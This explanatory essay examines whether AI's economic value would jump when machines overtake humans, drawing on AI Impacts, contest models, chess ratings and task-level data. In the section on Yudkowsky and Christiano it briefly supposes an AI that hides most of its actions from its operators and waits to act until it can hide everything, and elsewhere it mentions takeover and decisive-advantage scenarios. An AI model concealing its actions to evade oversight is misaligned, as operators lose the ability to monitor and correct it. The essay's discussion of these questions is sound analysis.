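# Would value jump when machines overtake humans? The human-competition threshold

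## What the argument says and what would count as a step

The human-competition threshold is a proposed reason to expect the value of artificial intelligence (AI) to rise abruptly at about the point where machines become better than people. People do most of the valuable thinking today. A small improvement that takes a machine from slightly worse to slightly better than the person who already does a job may therefore raise its value from very little to a great deal. The idea is part of a longer debate over whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or in a jump.

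The name comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a web page that Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, published on 23 February 2018 and last updated in May 2020. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. People had argued for years over whether AI would let some small group take over the world, and in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace complained that hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. Much of the evidence seemed to be in private conversations, so she started writing it down and collected eleven arguments for expecting a jump. She did not find any of them very compelling, but added that many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her and that she was probably missing things.

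The human-competition threshold is the last of the eleven arguments, and AI Impacts states it in three sentences. Even if no level of intelligence is special in nature, going from not quite competitive with humans to slightly better could bring "a step change in value generated" in a world that humans dominate. AI Impacts doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to be that someone who wants work done compares the machine with the person available, rather than with last year's machine. The person keeps the job until the machine can do it better, so improvements before that point change little. Because people do so many kinds of work, the same switch from person to machine could happen in a great many places.

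AI Impacts rated the argument weak because people differ widely in skill and how a machine compares with any one person depends on the task. It said it would reconsider if the human range (the span of performance on a task from a beginner to the best living person) turned out to be very narrow for some kind of ability that matters nearly everywhere.

### Where the threshold lies

The human-competition threshold is a special case of what AI Impacts calls a payoff threshold, where steady technical progress leads to a sudden jump in usefulness. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that gain a mile of range every year when the next island is ten miles away. For nine years the extra range doesn't help anyone reach the island. In the tenth year boats can reach it, although their range grew by the same one mile as in every other year.

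Payoff thresholds are not specific to AI. AI Impacts doubted that they produce many jumps in practice, since investors who see a large payoff ahead will spend heavily to reach it early. It added that even if such jumps were common, there would still need to be a reason to think AI especially prone to them. The human-competition argument, a special case of the threshold argument, is an attempt to give that reason. When a better lamp replaces a worse one, the effects are limited to what lighting is used for, but human labour goes into nearly everything, and a technology seldom overtakes something so widespread and important. The argument therefore places the threshold at human level and gives a reason to expect a large effect there.

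Other arguments for a jump rely on a threshold in AI's own capabilities, which would exist even if there were no humans to compete with. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to a lump of uranium, where adding a little more can make each neutron set off more than one other and start a runaway reaction. AI that builds better AI might be a similar feedback loop, and the modest differences between chimpanzee and human brains suggest that intelligence has at least one such threshold.

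This difference matters in practice because nobody knows where a threshold inside the machine lies, as the supplement stresses, whereas researchers can measure human performance by giving people and machines the same test. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that between 2023 and 2026 leading AI systems passed expert baselines on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions. If the human-competition argument is right, forecasters can at least track how close machines are to the threshold, one task at a time.

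### How to measure a jump

Almost any graph looks abrupt if one squeezes the time axis hard enough, so the debate needs a measure. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect, and it states the size in years of past progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

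size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose a technology had been gaining two units a year, scored 600 five years ago, and now scores 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the years that passed are subtracted, a burst of progress that only makes up the ground lost during a long standstill doesn't count as a discontinuity.

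AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) calls a jump of ten to a hundred years of progress moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Of the 38 technological trends it examined, 12 contained at least one jump that was both large and robust. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true rate for technology in general is presumably lower.

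For an example from AI, AI Impacts points to chess programs, whose Elo ratings rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress at once. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the expected score between them. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later and more careful AI Impacts study of the same Swedish rating list, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. It also attributes part of the jump to the testers, who had moved some of the programs to a faster computer at about the time that a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The study found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes IBM's Deep Blue beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Machines overtook the best human players without any large break in the trend of playing strength. This is consistent with the human-competition argument, which is that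 value would jump even if ability rose smoothly.

The measure depends a good deal on how one judges the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially. AI Impacts gets 11 or 13 years using a steeper curve that also fits the record.

Measures that start at zero are also a problem. The first Xootr scooter took the number of Xootr scooters in the world from none to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in a day, and AI Impacts excludes such cases as common and uninteresting. The human-competition argument comes close to describing such a case, because it assumes machines are worth almost nothing until they reach the threshold. If "income from machines that do this job" was zero until last month, its first appearance proves little. A better test is a broader quantity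 that people were already trying to improve before the machines came, such as the amount of the work that gets done or its cost.

### Fast change on a steady trend

A change can be very fast without being a discontinuity, as long as progress stays on its earlier curve. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, a forum post, separates three questions that people often confuse: whether progress breaks from its earlier curve, how steep the curve is, and how much calendar time passes. According to AI Impacts, even an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the improved AI speeds it up further, is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before.

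For example, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Over the full series of models, this length has doubled about every 196 days. A new model that doubles the record 196 days after the previous record is exactly on schedule, so its discontinuity is zero.

A change of slope is different from a discontinuity. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability, and found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Suppose Epoch had recorded only one new model, a full year after the rate changed. Its 15-point gain would equal just under two years of progress at the old rate. Since one year had passed, the discontinuity would be less than one year. When a faster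 trend seems to have set in, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point, and from then on the faster pace counts as normal. The faster pace has continued in Epoch's index, which a later analysis by the institute shows rising in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since September 2024.

These figures also show a weakness in the measure. At one doubling every 196 days, task length would double between 18 and 19 times in ten years, growing roughly 400,000-fold. To count as even a moderate discontinuity on METR's trend, a single model would have to go from one-minute tasks to tasks of more than three working years. A one-year jump would multiply task length by about 3.6, and many people would call that a shock. The ten-year bar was made for ships and bridges, and for AI it seems wiser to report the size of a jump and leave open whether it passes the bar.

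### What "value" can mean

AI Impacts speaks of a step change in "value generated", which could mean total output, market share or power. Total output is everything that people and machines together produce. Market share is the part of the work, and of the income from it, that goes to machines. Power is what one company, country or AI system can do against its rivals.

The machine's share of the work can jump even when output barely changes. Suppose an employer needs one translator. A person does work worth 100 a day, and a machine that costs the same to hire does work worth 99, so the employer keeps the person. Next year the machine's work is worth 101, and the employer switches. The machine's share of the work has gone from nothing to everything, while output has risen from 100 to 101. In general, an employer who can choose only one of the two gets the larger of the person's output and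 the machine's. As the machine improves, the employer's output stays flat until parity (the point where the machine equals this person at this task) and then climbs from that level, so its slope changes at parity but there is no step.

The argument alone quite easily implies a step change in market share, at least for a single job. A step change in total output requires a further condition, such as machines that cost far less than the people they replace, or useful new work for the person who lost the job.

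In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) study how different paths of AI progress affect what workers earn. Today's systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others, and developers are trying to make their abilities more even. Ide and Talamàs report that leading economists think this risks eroding the value of human skill by making machines closer substitutes for workers. Someone could accept this and still expect total output to grow at an unremarkable pace.

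Power and total output can also change separately. If every country received the same excellent machine at the same time, total output might jump without any country gaining on another. Conversely, European states ruled most of the Americas by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution began to multiply world output. AI Impacts evidently had this distinction in mind when it listed the share of world wealth held by a single entity among the measures in which AI might cause a jump.

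### Why forecasters care

The usual worry about a jump is that it leaves little warning. If machines earn almost nothing until they match people, there will be few profits or lost jobs beforehand to alert anyone who is not following the test results. A contributor to the forum discussion *takes on takeoff* adds that the time between a first alarming incident and a catastrophe might be very short, and that coordinating a slowdown would be harder. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* raises the possibility that gradual change could also be dangerous, because people would get used to each small change and notice the danger too late. A jump would at least alert them, though they might not have time to act.

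A jump may also favour whoever gets there first. On a smooth path, the runner-up has something nearly as good as the leader's, which is usually worth nearly as much, but a large enough jump breaks that pattern. According to AI Impacts, two scenarios arguably require a large discontinuity. In one, a party gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that nobody else can contest. In the other, a great deal depends on a single "deployment" event. Planning for either scenario makes sense only to the extent that a jump is likely. Grace thinks the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, but she considers this less likely. For this worry to apply, power relative to rivals has to jump, because a surge in total output that everyone shared would give nobody a lead.

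## The case for a step: rewards that depend on beating a rival

AI Impacts rejected the human-competition argument but allowed for a possible exception. It wrote that competing with one particular person would be unlikely to produce a threshold without something like a requirement that someone hire either the person or the machine. Such requirements are fairly common. For example, a vacancy usually goes to one applicant, and a court has to find for one side. Economists call these situations contests, where reward depends on doing better than a rival rather than on how well one does. Contests offer the best case for a step change in value, since a small improvement that changes who comes first can shift the whole reward from one competitor to another.

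### Steady progress and sudden defeat

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from summer 2025 that he published that December, that steady progress can end in sudden defeat. Engines improved steadily for two centuries before most American horses disappeared within about two decades. Chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year for forty years, he said, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% of them ten years later. In his own job, he used to answer new colleagues' questions, and within six months the company's model Claude was answering most of them.

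Chess is the best of his examples to check, because it is a pure contest with a long numerical record. The example from his own job is harder to use because he compares it with the steady growth of worldwide spending on AI data centres, and spending could rise smoothly even if ability jumped.

The Elo system turns a rating lead into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

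expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the expected score for a player with a 100-point lead as 64%. The expected score rises to 91% with a 400-point lead and 99% with an 800-point lead. Plotted against the lead, it forms an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the players are equal and almost flat at both ends.

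Jones's figures don't quite fit this formula. A player expected to score 90% is rated about 382 points above the opponent, so a machine has to gain about 763 points to go from scoring 10% to scoring 90%. At 50 points a year, that takes a little over 15 years. In ten years the machine gains only 500 points, enough to bring a grandmaster's score down from 81% to 19% if parity falls in the middle. To match Jones's dates, programs would have had to gain about 76 points a year. If anything, 763 points is too few, because Jones refers to games won, and a player who wins 90% of games and draws a few of the others scores more than 90%.

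If machines reached parity with the best human in 2006, the human would have expected about 85% of the points in 2000 and 24% in 2010, which is still a large reversal. But the date of parity is uncertain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, yet according to Jones, grandmasters were still winning nine games in ten in 2000. Jones presumably had ordinary programs in mind, and Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine. If parity came in 1997, though, the same formula gives the human 30% in 2000 and 2% in 2010.

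Human and computer ratings are also hard to compare. The Swedish list that AI Impacts used for its chess study is based on games between programs. The Elo formula depends only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to every program on the list would not change any of its predictions. Putting people and programs on the same scale requires games between them. Even then, 50 points gained against other programs may be worth more or less than 50 points against a person, so fifteen years is a rough figure.

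The curve is still S-shaped after all these corrections. Ten years before parity, a year of progress at Jones's rate raises the machine's expected score from about 5% to 7%. In the year centred on parity, it adds about seven percentage points. The person being overtaken therefore sees the machine gain ground roughly four times as fast as a decade earlier, although the programmers are improving it no faster than before. This acceleration is gradual, and no year's gain is much larger than the previous year's.

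Some readers of Princeton CITP's earlier writing on chess objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential progress. Princeton CITP grants that one could exponentiate everyone's rating and predict results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference, which would make the graph of progress curve upwards. But the predicted scores would be the same, so the contest argument does not depend on the choice of scale.

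### When a small lead decides everything

Chess is a fairly forgiving contest, since a player 100 points behind still takes more than a third of the points. Other contests are harsher, and economists have a general formula for the difference. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, starts from a version that the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying:

p = x^m ÷ (x^m + y^m)

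Here x is what the first side brings to the contest, such as money, troops or skill, and y is what the second side brings. p is the first side's chance of winning or, if the rivals can divide the prize, its share. The exponent m sets how much a lead matters. If m is 1, a side with a 10% edge wins only 52% of the time.

| m | Chance of winning with a 10% edge | Improvement needed to go from a 10% to a 90% chance | Time needed at 10% improvement a year |
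|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 81-fold | 46 years |
| 10 | 72% | 55% | 4.6 years |
| 50 | 99% | 9% | 11 months |

With m at 50, the result is very like the proposed step. If a machine improves by 10% once a year and passes its human rival halfway through one of these improvements, its share of the prize in three successive years is less than 0.1%, then 8%, then 92%. The last gain comes from the usual 10% improvement in ability, but it equals about ten years of progress at the previous year's pace. Subtracting the year that passed gives a discontinuity of about nine years.

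When m is 1 or below, each extra unit of x adds less to the chance of winning than the one before it, with no change in this pattern at parity. The curve is S-shaped only when m is above 1, and its steepest point then comes slightly before the sides are equal. Hirshleifer thought this was wrong for war, where he saw "an enormous gain" in going from slightly fewer forces than the enemy to slightly more. He proposed a second formula based on the difference between the two sides. Its curve is steepest exactly at equality and has the same shape as the Elo curve.

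Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, point out that the two formulas are equivalent if one takes logarithms of what each side brings. So chess also has an m, once we choose what x measures. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, gives a gain of 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of a chess program's hardware. If x is hardware, m is therefore between about 0.25 and 0.5, and a program with 10% more hardware than an otherwise equal rival would win barely more than half the points. Programs overtook grandmasters because hardware and software improved many times over, and it still took them about four decades to get from beginner level past Kasparov. How abruptly a machine starts to win depends on both m and how fast x grows, so fast growth in x can make up for a low m.

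A contest has a large m mainly when luck matters little. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which each side's performance is its effort combined with a random element, and the better performance wins. When the random element swamps effort, m is close to zero and the contest is a lottery. As the random element shrinks, m grows without limit, and the contest approaches an auction in which the highest bidder always wins. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published some equations of combat that assume this extreme: the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting quality, is certain to win. In such a contest, a side's chance of winning would jump from zero to one as it overtook its rival.

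Real contests don't produce a perfectly sharp step. Hirshleifer lists refuges for the losing side, poor information, and victors who get tired or distracted. Draws can also matter. If a lead has to exceed some minimum to count as a win, as in one of the models that Jia and colleagues review, then barely passing the rival brings nothing. But awarding a single prize for a long series of rounds makes a small advantage more decisive, because luck averages out. Someone who wins 55% of individual games, with no draws, wins a 101-game match about 84% of the time.

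A little evidence comes from actual fighting. Hirshleifer cites the military historian T. N. Dupuy, who studied battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Dupuy's curves are generally steepest near equal forces, shifted slightly because, in his view, German units fought more effectively. This supports the S-shape for war, but it doesn't show whether the curve is steep enough there for a difference of a few per cent to be decisive.

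### Rivals who give up

A contest with a gentle curve can also produce a jump, because people who expect to lose may stop trying. In Hirshleifer's difference formula, the parameter k plays the same role as m. With k at 0.04 and a prize worth 200 to one side, that side does best by spending about 44 more than its opponent, as long as the opponent spends less than about 125. Above that level, it does best by spending nothing. A small increase in the opponent's spending past that level therefore cuts this side's spending from about 169 to zero and its chance of winning from 85% to under 1%. Hirshleifer calls this outcome one-sided submission and notes that Tullock's ratio formula cannot produce it.

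An improving machine is like an opponent who keeps raising its effort, so people might leave a field suddenly even if their chances had been declining slowly. This seems most likely where entering the field takes a large investment of time or money. An unemployed translator loses little by applying for one more job, but a student deciding whether to train six years for a profession has a lot to lose, and may give up on it while people still win most of the work. How suddenly people leave also depends on how much they differ in what they would have to invest and what they hope to gain, and the two-player model leaves out these differences.

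### Pay that follows rank

So far the prize has been fixed, but some markets make it much larger for whoever comes first. The economist Robert H. Frank, writing in Evonomics, gives the example of opera. Recordings and cinema broadcasts let audiences everywhere hear the best performers, while local companies have been closing. When one performance can serve everybody, few people have a reason to pay for the second best, and a slight difference in quality can decide whether a performer has a world career or none. Economists call these superstar markets. Software seems well suited to them because one good program can serve a very large number of customers.

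Frank also describes a company with annual earnings of $10 billion that has narrowed its search for a chief executive to two finalists. If earnings would be 3% higher under the better finalist, choosing that person is worth $300 million a year. Only one finalist can have the job, so the runner-up gets nothing from it despite being nearly as good. A machine that was the second-best candidate for every such job would earn nothing, but with a modest improvement it could get all of them.

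The human-competition argument is most persuasive here, but it assumes that the board can tell which finalist is better. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, say that measuring how each possible candidate would affect a firm's profits is prohibitively expensive. Firms instead judge candidates by their performance in lower positions, which depends partly on luck. A machine 3% better than its rival might therefore lose quite often.

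Lazear and Rosen explain why firms pay by rank. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, and it is hard to believe that their skill tripled that day. Lazear and Rosen treat the president's salary as a prize that makes everyone below work harder for the chance of winning it. The margin of victory doesn't affect the amount. In their model, where workers don't mind risk, prizes lead people to invest just as much in their skills as payment per unit of output would. Firms choose between the two methods according to what they can observe. Salespeople usually get paid for what they sell because their output is easy to count, whereas executives compete for promotion.

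So the sudden rise in pay near the top of a company is a poor guide to what a slightly better machine would be worth there. The high salary is partly meant to make the people who want the job work harder, and a machine president would not motivate them in the same way. Lazear and Rosen also found that promotion contests work only when chance plays a significant part, because competing is pointless if the winner is obvious in advance. Employers who use these contests therefore have reason to avoid the very large m that a sharp step requires.

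### Which kinds of work are contests

War and computer security are probably the clearest cases. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, and a defence that would have stopped last year's attackers may be useless against someone slightly better. In financial trading, the first to notice that a share is too cheap takes the profit, and anyone a moment later finds the price has already moved. For trades that depend on speed, m must be extremely large, but luck plays a much larger part in a bet on where an industry will be in ten years, and a small advantage in judgement might take decades to show.

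Lawsuits are contests too, but one side usually has the better case. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the contest formula that gives each side a weight, and economists have applied versions of it to litigation. Suppose the facts give one side four times the weight of the other. With equally good lawyers, the weaker side wins one case in five. To reach even odds, its lawyer has to be four times as good if m is 1, or about 15% better if m is 10. A machine lawyer that has just passed the opposing human would tip close cases but leave many of the others as they were.

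Teaching is different, because a child who learns fractions benefits whether or not a better teacher works in the next town. If the child has no teacher, a machine that teaches 95% as well as a good teacher is worth nearly as much as that teacher, and a much worse machine is still worth having. The same goes for nursing the sick, growing food and repairing roofs. Most paid work seems to be like this, so where people are scarce or too expensive, machines can start to add value long before they match human performance.

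People may have to compete for work that is not itself a contest. A school's only mathematics teacher, for example, had to beat the other applicants to get the job, though the teaching itself is production. Machines' share of such jobs can therefore jump when they reach parity with humans, even if the pupils barely notice a difference. Some teaching is also competitive in itself. A tutor for a competitive entrance examination is paid to put pupils ahead of other children, and when one pupil gets the last place at the university, another goes without.

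### A prize that changes hands

In a pure contest, the winner's gain is the loser's loss. If a slightly better machine wins a lawsuit over an inheritance, the inheritance stays the same size. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* compares two kinds of theory. In rent-seeking models the prize is fixed, so an additional participant only means that more people divide it. In production-and-conflict models, participants also make things, so a newcomer enlarges the total. Jones's chess example belongs with the first kind, since a tournament awards the same number of points whoever plays. Even instant and complete defeat of the grandmasters would not have raised total output.

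Contests can even reduce output, because effort spent on winning is not available for anything else. Under Tullock's formula, two equal rivals who each try to maximise their own gain will each spend m/4 of the prize's value. Together they spend half its value when m is 1 and all of it when m is 2. Above 2, the calculation no longer gives a stable answer, but rivals have most reason to waste resources on fighting each other in the harsher contests, which are also where the argument for a step is strongest.

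Output has no step at parity even in Frank's example of the chief executive, where the better candidate really does add $300 million, because earnings rise in proportion to talent. A candidate who is 0.1% better adds $10 million, and one who is 0.001% better adds $100,000. The same is true when an employer replaces one translator with a machine, although the size of the chief executive's company makes the slope steeper. Part of the extra earnings may also come from competitors.

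Power is a better candidate for a step because it is relative. A country whose machines have just become better strategists than any general could gain a great deal over a country that still relies on generals, if war is as decisive as Lanchester assumed. Its advantage over a third country with nearly the same machines depends on the same m. If programs improve by 50 rating points a year, as in chess, a rival whose program is one year behind can still expect to score 43%. In a contest with m at 50 and machines that improve by 10% a year, a rival one year behind would win less than 1% of the time.

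Leads also shrink when a skill has a natural ceiling. A chess player who errs on one move in a hundred plays about half of all fifty-move games perfectly. The player at least draws those games, and so takes at least a quarter of the points even from an opponent who never errs. In 2018, Princeton CITP cited research that put a perfect player's rating at around 3600, and suggested that DeepMind's AlphaZero might already be at 3500. If both figures are right, no later program could expect to take more than 64% of the points against AlphaZero. War and trading have no obvious ceiling.

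When both sides of a contest can buy the same machine, the advantage largely cancels out. If two litigants replace their lawyers with identical software, their odds again depend on the facts of the case. They may save on fees, but neither gains on the other, even though the market share for that work has moved completely from lawyers to machines.

Economists also model patent races as contests, but these races produce something new as well as awarding a fixed prize. The first laboratory to make a drug can take the whole patent, and a laboratory that would have finished a month later may get nothing. A slightly better machine that decides who comes first can be worth the full value of the patent to its owner, while patients get the drug only one month sooner.

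## The case against a step: many people, many tasks

AI Impacts gave two replies to the human-competition argument: people differ in skill, and the gap between a person and a machine differs by task. A machine therefore passes beginners first, then competent workers and, perhaps much later, the best person alive. Even compared with a single person, it may already be better at proofreading but much worse at interviewing people.

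Someone who accepts these replies can still agree that a machine takes over one task from one person all at once. But this happens in different years for different people and tasks, so the total changes gradually.

### One person and one machine

When an employer has to choose between a translator and a machine, output is the larger of what the person would produce (h) and what the machine would produce (m):

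output = max(h, m)

As the translator example showed, the graph of output changes slope at parity but doesn't jump, while the machine's share of the task goes from none to all.

Even this formula favors the human-competition argument, since it assumes that either the human or the machine can work, but not both. If a hospital has more scans than its radiologist can read, and a worse reading is better than none, both can work. Output is then h + m, which neither jumps nor starts rising faster when the machine overtakes the human.

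A person and a machine can also divide a job. Suppose a clerk's letters are worth 100 and her bookkeeping 60, while a machine is equally good at both and improves by 10 a year on each. An employer who must choose one or the other keeps the clerk, and gets 160, until the machine reaches 80 on each task. An employer who can split the job gives the machine the bookkeeping two years before that, when it reaches 60, and the letters two years after, when it reaches 100. When the machine is at 80, splitting the job yields 180. With splitting, value starts growing by 10 a year at the first handover and by 20 a year at the second, instead of going from no growth to 20 a year all at once.

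*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses the same rule in a formal model. Each worker has two tasks and uses the machine for a task only if the machine does it better than the worker. Because workers differ in skill, some gain from a machine that others have no use for.

The model assumes that workers know how good the machine is. In practice many employers will switch late because they don't trust the machine yet, they have to retrain their staff, or the law forbids it. If a firm's people produce 100 and it waits until the machine can produce 120, its output jumps by 20, though part of that may only cover the cost of switching. Delay can therefore turn the corner into a step. This would happen across a whole economy only if most firms switched at about the same time, which is most likely where a single regulator decides for everyone, as with driverless cars.

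### When mistakes are expensive

From a distance, the corner itself can look like a step. For tasks such as recognising faces or reading scans, researchers usually report an error rate. People's error rate stays about the same, while the machine's tends to fall by a constant proportion each year. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, then

value per decision = R − (R − W) × e

where e is the lower of the two error rates. Suppose people get 10% of cases wrong, a right answer is worth 100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the machine halves its errors every two years. Value stays at 90 until parity. It reaches 95 two years later and 97.5 after four years, then creeps towards 100. More than nine-tenths of the possible improvement arrives within seven years, so on a graph covering a century this would look like a sudden rise. But it is a small one, of 11% at most.

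The rise is much larger if mistakes are very harmful. Suppose a wrong answer does 800 worth of damage, as a missed tumour might. People's work is then worth only 10 per decision on average, and someone who got 12% of decisions wrong would do more harm than good. Two years after parity the machine's work is worth 55, so value has risen more than fivefold without jumping at any moment. For a single task, this is about as close to a step as total output gets when the machine's ability improves smoothly. It requires a job that people do barely well enough to be worth employing, and most paid jobs presumably leave more margin.

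### Adding up the thresholds

One way to model the whole economy is to rate people and machines on the same scale, as in chess. Assume that human skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points, so about two-thirds of people are within 300 points of the average, and that machines gain 50 points a year, Jones's figure for chess. The 5th and 95th percentiles of human skill are 987 points apart, so machines take about 20 years to get from one to the other.

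Now suppose machines are further ahead on some tasks than on others, with a standard deviation of 400 points. If this variation is independent of the differences between people, the combined standard deviation is √(300² + 400²) = 500 points. Machines then need 33 years to go from winning 5% of all person-task pairings to winning 95%. Each pairing still switches from human to machine in an instant, but only 4% switch even in the fastest year. By AI Impacts' measure, once machines have 1% of the work, no year's extra progress is worth more than about three months at the previous year's pace.

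Total output grows even more smoothly. Improving a machine adds nothing on tasks that people still do better, so each year's growth equals the machines' improvement multiplied by the share of the work they already do. A 50-point improvement raises average performance by 2.5 points when machines do 5% of the work, by 25 points when they do half, and by 47.5 points when they do 95%. This assumes that every rating point is worth the same, which won't be quite true of real work, but the growth clearly builds up over the whole transition instead of arriving when machines match people.

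The spreads of 300 and 400 are invented, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

| Spread among people | Spread among tasks | Time from 5% to 95% at 50 points a year | Time at 500 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | none | 20 years | 2 years |
| 300 | 400 | 33 years | 3.3 years |
| 30 | 400 | 26 years | 2.6 years |
| 30 | none | 2 years | 10 weeks |

The last two rows help explain why AI Impacts said that changing its mind would take both a very narrow human range and an ability that matters nearly everywhere. If tasks still differ as much as before, making people almost identical shortens the passage only from 33 years to 26. Something like a step appears only if people are nearly equal and one ability decides nearly every task. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that people are that close together in any real sense.

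The two replies remove the jump, but the right-hand column shows that the change could still be fast. At 500 points a year, with both spreads in place, machines could have 7% of the work one year, 31% the next, then 69% and then 93%. The rise from 31% to 69% would severely disrupt the labour market, even though it would have taken only about seven months longer at the previous year's pace.

The calculation also gives every pairing the same weight. If a single task accounts for a large part of all value, the year machines take it over matters more than other years. AI research is the obvious candidate, since better AI researchers would also raise the number of points machines gain each year.

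### A test on ordinary work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested two pictures of how automation reaches real jobs. They took more than 6,600 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do, gave examples of them to 41 language models, and had experienced workers rate the answers. In a crashing wave, models go within a short time from nearly always failing at some set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve gradually at almost all tasks at the same time.

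The results suggest that the models improved gradually across tasks of all lengths. Their success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, and newer models beat older ones by roughly the same amount on short tasks as on long ones. The models also did not become competitive with people at a single point. Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without editing, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

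Models are improving quickly, though. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from about 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If success keeps following the same S-shaped curve at that pace, it will take about 16 years to rise from 5% to 95% on a given task. Mertens and colleagues expect models to match an average worker on 85% to 96% of these tasks by 2030, although they regard this as a fast scenario because progress may slow.

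The flat curve shows that task length is a weak predictor of whether a model can do a task. It doesn't rule out a sharp threshold for every task, because the curve would also be flat if those thresholds were scattered among short and long tasks alike. A worker whose task fell on the wrong side of its threshold could still lose out unexpectedly. Disagreement between raters would also flatten the curve. METR, which tests mostly software work with clear right answers, finds that success falls much more steeply as tasks get longer, so programmers may see something closer to a wave.

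Mertens and colleagues also left out purely physical work and kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. Success rates presumably vary more across the whole economy. Even within their sample, success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% on the text-based parts of installation and repair, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the recent pace.

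### Slightly worse predecessors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *Takeoff Speeds*, published on the same day in February 2018 as Grace's post. He reasoned that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as much. If so, the effects of AI would build up before the most powerful systems arrive.

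This argument works best well above human level, where each AI mainly competes with the AI before it. Near human level, the slightly worse machine is slightly worse than a person, so according to the human-competition argument it has nothing to do. Christiano needs something like AI Impacts' replies to answer this. A translation program slightly worse than the best translator is still better than most translators, and it may translate contracts better than even the best translator does.

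Guns, for example, replaced earlier weapons unevenly. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a forum post, the arquebus of the fifteenth century was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. An army that needed to train recruits quickly had a reason to switch long before an army that needed marksmen. The post treats nuclear weapons as the opposite case, because a chain reaction doesn't occur until several breakthroughs are in place, and an almost complete bomb is mostly useless.

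The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is invalid to infer that a slightly worse system will have almost as much effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. His examples include AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The original version was not good enough to start replacing other ways of finding these shapes, but its successor, AlphaFold 2, was. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

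AlphaFold 2 is the most relevant of these examples, because it overtook an existing way of doing the work. Laboratory methods are presumably far more alike in accuracy than human workers are in skill, so a program can pass most of them at about the same time. This supports AI Impacts' view that the width of the range is what matters. The concealment example depends on a threshold in what the AI can get away with, which has little to do with how much human skill varies.

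The two men also disagree about chimpanzees, which have most of a human's brain but almost none of a human's impact. Christiano argues that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful and will find the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence isn't general enough, and that developers may stumble on such generality as suddenly as evolution did. If he is right, machines' ability itself jumps, and spreading the thresholds across people and tasks does little to smooth the rise in value. In the model above, a single new system that gained 2,000 points would win most of the pairings at once.

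### Slow adoption

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, reject thresholds for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because a technology has to spread through the economy before it changes much. Businesses have to develop products, train people and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3% and was remarkable for how long it continued.

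They also think that "humans are a moving target". When machines make a task cheap, people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. And because building a useful product takes different work in every field, machines may become able to do most tasks in one industry many years before they can in another. This is similar to AI Impacts' second reply, but it is about industries instead of tasks.

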